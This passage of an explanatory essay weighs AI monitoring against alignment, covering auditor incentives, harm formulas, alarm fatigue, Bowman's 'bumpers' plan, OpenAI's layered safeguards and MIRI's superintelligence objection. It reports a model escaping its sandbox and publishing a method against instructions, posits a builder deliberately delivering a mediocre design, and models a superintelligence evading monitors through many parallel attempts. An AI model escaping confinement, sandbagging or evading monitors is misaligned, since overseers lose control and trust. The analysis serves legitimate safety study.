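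Outside evaluators have a milder version of this problem because they depend on the developer for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but its researchers write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive claims. Evaluators rarely admit such pressure, though others presumably feel it too.

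Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, asks how a government could pay auditors so that they do good work when it can't tell a good auditor from a poor one. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A good auditor pays for better tools and staff and can catch unsafe companies, while a poor auditor saves the money and catches none. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has before deciding whether to develop its AI safely. Skipping precautions gets a product to market sooner but risks a disaster. Over time, auditors copy more profitable auditors, and companies copy more profitable companies.

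The government could pay a flat fee for every audit, but bad auditors would then always earn more than good ones. It could pay auditors for catching unsafe behaviour, which Bova calls an adversarial incentive. Or it could pay all auditors except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught, which Bova calls a vigilant incentive.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. The payment is 4, good auditing costs 1, a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies, and the government later discovers half of all misses. The auditors' average earnings are:

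| Payment rule | Good auditor, unsafe company | Good auditor, safe company | Poor auditor, unsafe company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1.4 | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 2.2 | 3 | 2 |

The adversarial rule works at first, because a good auditor earns 1.4 and a poor one earns nothing. But some companies will learn to behave safely whenever they have a good auditor. The good auditor then has nothing to catch and loses money on every audit. Auditors stop investing in quality, and the companies can go back to behaving unsafely. Under the vigilant rule, a good auditor earns the most when its presence keeps the company safe.

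Bova finds that adversarial incentives can keep a lasting market for good auditing from forming, and recommends vigilant incentives instead. The same reasoning applies inside the payment company. If managers judge the monitoring team by how many incidents it catches, the team looks least useful when its monitors deter misconduct or lead engineers to fix the causes. Managers may then cut its budget. They could instead fund the team steadily and hold it accountable for incidents discovered in other ways.

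The vigilant rule also shows how good the last checker in the chain has to be. Let *g* be the payment, *c* the cost of good auditing and *q* the chance that the government discovers a miss. In the simplified version, a good auditor that keeps its company safe earns *g* − *c*, and a poor auditor with an unsafe company earns *g*(1 − *q*). Good auditing pays better if

*q* > *c*/*g*.

With these numbers, the government has to discover only a quarter of the poor auditor's misses, and it can make up for weaker detection by paying more. The final checker therefore doesn't need to be more accurate than everyone below it. But if it never discovers a miss, the vigilant rule is just a flat fee. This is why Bova stresses that governments need their own strong capacity to monitor the AI market.

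Stronger auditing can also slow down companies whose products carry little risk, and a government will rarely know in advance how large the risk is. Bova finds that private auditors handle both problems better than a government that regulates companies directly. But the benefits are smaller in a market of about 10 AI companies than in one of 50, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

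To apply a vigilant rule, someone also has to establish after an incident what the auditors or monitors should have caught. METR's investigation could not establish this because METR and OpenAI had agreed that it would not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

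## Can monitoring make up for a badly aligned builder?

A company that knows how well its monitors work still has to decide how badly aligned a builder they can make up for. The harm it should expect is

expected harm = *N* × *b* × *m* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of runs, *b* the share of runs that involve misconduct, *m* the share of misconduct that the monitors miss and *D* the average damage from a missed case. Suppose the payment company's builders complete 100,000 runs, 0.5% of them involve misconduct, the monitor misses 2% of it, and each missed case costs $50,000. Ten cases get through, at a cost of $500,000.

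The cost would fall to $50,000 if either the builder misbehaved a tenth as often or the monitor missed a tenth as much. By this calculation, the company should buy whichever improvement is cheaper. The claim that monitors can take the place of alignment relies on the same calculation, which depends on assumptions that often fail.

### When changing one rate changes the other

The comparison assumes that the company can improve *b* or *m* without changing the other. But when failures are correlated, *m* depends on which kinds of misconduct the builder commits, so changing the builder can also change the miss rate. Suppose the monitor catches 490 of the 500 bad runs, but the other ten are of a kind it never recognises. Training it on more examples like the 490 might raise its score on planted cases, but it would still miss the same ten.

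Improving the builder might not help either. Retraining it on whatever the monitor flags could eliminate all 490 cases the monitor catches and leave the ten it misses. The misconduct rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.01%, but the miss rate would rise from 2% to 100%, and the company would still lose $500,000.

### Damage before the alarm

The formula also counts a caught case as harmless. If *d* is the damage that a caught case does before anyone stops it, the expected harm is

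*N* × *b* × [*mD* + (1 − *m*)*d*].

With *d* at $2,000, the two tenfold improvements are no longer equal:

| | Cost of missed cases | Cost of caught cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original builder and monitor | $500,000 | $980,000 | $1,480,000 |
| Builder misbehaves a tenth as often | $50,000 | $98,000 | $148,000 |
| Monitor misses a tenth as much | $50,000 | $998,000 | $1,048,000 |

The better builder removes 90% of the harm, compared with only 29% for the better monitor. With these numbers, the company would gain more from stopping caught cases faster than from catching more of them. Cutting *d* to $200 would reduce the total to $598,000.

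Sometimes nobody can undo the damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task with a public leaderboard. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but it got out of its sandbox and submitted its new method to the public project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen and used the method, and later record-breaking entries cited it. If the payment company's builder published customers' card numbers, closing the page would also come too late.

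Responders can also lose time after a monitor detects a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A builder that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in 2.5 hours.

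OpenAI has since shortened the last step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, and that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Those 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the misconduct.

### Work that no monitor can judge

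For some work, a monitor's miss rate can't be usefully measured. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty to a lack of ground truth. If a person can read a transcript and see whether it is problematic, developers can fix the fault and try again. But a system smarter than its overseers may produce work too complex for them to understand, with flaws too subtle for them to catch.

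Suppose the payment company asks its builder to design a new method of detecting fraud. The builder deliberately delivers a mediocre design, which works but lets through more fraud than the best design it could have produced. The design passes every test, and nobody knows how much better the builder could have done. The company can't label this run as bad, so it can't count it in a monitor's miss rate or train a monitor to recognise it. The company would eventually learn about a disastrous design from sales figures and complaints, but it might never discover that a working design was mediocre.

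How hard the work is to check depends on more than the builder's ability. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluids. If agents like these produce a formal proof, a proof checker can still verify it. The fraud design takes much less ability and is harder to check. A company could therefore use a badly aligned builder only for work with a decisive test, but it would lose much of what it wanted a capable builder for.

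### Better builders make alarms less believable

As the builder improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, the monitor caught 98% of misconduct and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. When misconduct fell from 0.5% to 0.05% of runs, the share of alarms that were real fell from about 9% to about 1%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewers would need 17 hours to find each real case, up from 1.9 hours.

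The company is still clearly better off, because the monitor now misses one case instead of ten. But its reviewers have almost as many alarms to read as before.

If reviewers start to skim, the company loses part of what it gained from the better builder. Nobody has measured how much reviewers miss, but suppose they recognise 90% of real cases when 9% of alarms are real, and only 60% when 1% are. They would stop 441 of the 500 bad runs with the old builder and about 29 of the 50 with the new one. The number that get through would fall from 59 to about 21, so a builder with a tenth as many bad runs would reduce the harm less than threefold.

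The company could respond by switching to the higher alarm threshold from the earlier example, which has a 0.5% false alarm rate and an 80% catch rate. About 7% of alarms would then be real. If the reviewers' attention recovered to 90%, they would stop 36 of the 50 bad runs and miss 14 instead of 21.

That threshold suits a builder with a good record, though. If the company replaced the builder with a new model that misbehaved in 0.5% of runs, 140 of the 500 bad runs would get through, compared with 59 at the old threshold. So a company that relaxes its monitors as its builder improves should tighten them again for each new builder, even if the developer says it is better aligned.

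### Monitors are models too

A more basic objection to using monitors as a substitute is that a monitor agent is itself a model, which developers make by much the same methods as the builder. If those methods can't guarantee that the builder has good aims, they can't guarantee it for the monitor either. On this argument, monitoring doesn't solve the alignment problem, because developers would still have to align the monitor.

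The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound. That claim concerns AI systems that do alignment research, a far more demanding job than reading a refund page, so it supports the objection only for the hardest kinds of monitoring.

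One reply is that a monitor has a narrower task and less power than a builder. The builder may need to write code and run commands for hours, while the monitor may only have to answer whether the fraud check is still on. The company can test the monitor on thousands of cases where the correct answer is known. And if the monitor can only flag changes, the worst it can do is stay silent or raise false alarms. The company suffers sabotage only if the builder misbehaves and the monitor lets it pass.

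The protection a monitor gives depends on how closely it is related to the builder. Suppose any given model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim that would lead it to betray the company. If the builder and monitor are different models with unrelated flaws, the chance that both have such an aim is 1%. If they are copies of one model, the chance is still 10%.

A monitor that never reports anything can also leave the company worse off than it would be with no monitor. The company might give a builder access to live payments only because it believes a monitor is watching, and a badly aligned builder could then use that access to do harm it couldn't have done otherwise.

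The reply works best for narrow questions with clear answers. A company that asks "did the builder do anything wrong in this redesign of 200 files?" needs a monitor with broad knowledge and good judgement, probably a model much like the builder. Monitors also tend to gain more powers. The one OpenAI added for its long-running internal model can pause a session, and its investigative agents look into suspicious cases as well as score them. A monitor with such powers could halt a payment system on its busiest day.

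A monitor still adds something despite this objection, because getting honest answers to one narrow question is easier than getting good conduct across every task, and a company can test for that honesty more thoroughly. But the company still has to get those answers from a model, and METR couldn't establish that Sol, the model that analysed transcripts for its investigation, was answering honestly.

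### Many chances to correct a model

Few developers defend monitoring as a full substitute for alignment. It is more common to expect alignment to be imperfect and use checks to find out when it has failed. In Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Samuel R. Bowman grants that developers may not solve alignment, but says that "we can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment".

Under this plan, a developer trains a model as well as it can and audits it several times along the way, using many methods at once. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once a model passes, the developer starts to release it but keeps monitoring it, and if a serious warning sign appears, the developer repeats the process. Audits are the main bumpers, with monitoring in everyday use as a second line of defense.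 Bowman wants "many largely-independent lines of defense" and thinks about half a dozen good ones would be enough.

After an alarm, the developer retrains the model instead of continuing to use a builder it knows is badly aligned, so this plan differs from the substitution claim. Bowman distinguishes the plan from research on using a model safely no matter how badly aligned it is.

A simple calculation shows what the plan depends on. Let *u* be the chance that a training attempt produces a badly aligned model, and *m* the chance that such a model gets past every bumper. If well-aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is badly aligned is

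*um* / (*um* + 1 − *u*).

Suppose six bumpers each miss half of all badly aligned models, and their misses are unrelated. Then *m*, the chance that a badly aligned model passes all six, is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If 20% of training attempts produce a badly aligned model, the first model to pass has only a 0.4% chance of being badly aligned. If 95% do, the chance is 23%. The bumpers are a good filter only if ordinary training already works fairly often.

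In the second case, the developer would need about 15 attempts on average before a model passed, so a long series of failures is a reason to distrust a model that eventually passes. Bowman adds that each round of retraining favours models that the tests don't catch, which raises *m*. A developer with excellent and varied bumpers might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three bumpers, a handful of attempts could be too many.

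Bowman wrote the plan for AI systems at roughly the level of human experts, including those that will do AI safety research. In April 2025, Bowman wrote that developers had not yet failed badly at alignment, and that thorough testing before release could probably have caught nearly all the natural misalignment seen until then. This fits the events of 2026 less well, because OpenAI's long-running model did things in internal use that its existing tests had missed. Those tests were narrower than the audits Bowman has in mind. Limited, monitored use did reveal the problems, as the second line of bumpers is meant to, but only after the model had published its method.

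### OpenAI's four safeguards

In November 2026, OpenAI described its own approach as a combination of "model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, and monitoring". Blocking safeguards are classifiers and reviewers that stop dangerous requests or actions. 日本時事新聞 sets out how their weight changes as a model moves towards release:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
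| Research | Training and testing in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many kinds of work for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI considers alignment research too immature for a developer to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage, so it depends on checks outside the model at that stage. This comes closest to using monitors in place of alignment, and it is tolerable because the model has access to very little. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment as the model gains access to real systems. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI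 has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards.

The payment company could do the same with an unproven builder. It could start the builder on a copy of the refund system that handles no real money, have monitors read everything, and give the builder access to the real system only after a long record of good conduct.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated the idea earlier, describing layers arranged so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". In the September case, the isolation failed and the model reached the internet even though the monitoring worked. A monitor that responds after the event can limit an incident but can't prevent it.

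OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also suggests why developers combine these safeguards. After pausing the model's internal use, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, though a few weeks of limited use is a short trial. Because the training and the monitoring changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to these results.

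OpenAI also can't yet put reliable numbers into the harm formula. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. According to the paper, they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that earlier systems didn't show.

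### Systems far beyond human ability

MIRI's position is about a different kind of system, artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. MIRI expects such a system to pursue its goals persistently, and therefore to treat a monitor, like any other restriction, as an obstacle. It compares such a system to Stockfish, a chess program that adapts to whatever its opponent does and always plays to win.

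MIRI sees no workaround for an AI system with the wrong goals. Burying it underground without a network connection could keep it from doing harm, but it would then be useless, and people build AI to affect the world. A monitor might recognise the danger, but that wouldn't show anyone how to make the system safe, and less cautious developers could carry on.

In the harm formula, *D* now includes human extinction, so even a tiny miss rate is too high. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to prepare many attempts at once, only one of which has to succeed. Suppose that monitors and other safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts. If the system makes one attempt at a time and people shut it down for good after the first failure, it has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anyone who thinks outside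 checks could stop a superintelligence has to explain why it would be limited to something like the first case.

MIRI argues mostly from general principles and comparisons, because nobody can yet run the experiment. Its argument gives little reason to doubt that a monitor can catch a present-day builder disabling a fraud check. The argument does matter for open-ended work by systems whose plans people can't follow, where monitors would have to judge those plans too.

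Bowman agrees with part of this. He expects the assumptions in *Putting up Bumpers* to start failing once systems reason substantially better than people, because alignment will become harder and models may find ways past the bumpers that no human tester thought of. He hopes that by then AI systems with roughly human-level research ability will be doing much of the safety work. OpenAI also believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but calls this "not yet proven".

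MIRI's objection to unaligned helpers applies here only if those AI researchers are unaligned, which the bumpers are supposed to rule out. Developers can test the bumpers on models at that level by planting flaws and watching real use, but they can't test the next step in the same way. MIRI points out that a real chance to take over puts a superintelligence in a different situation, so good behaviour without that chance may not carry over. It therefore wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until people know how to align it.
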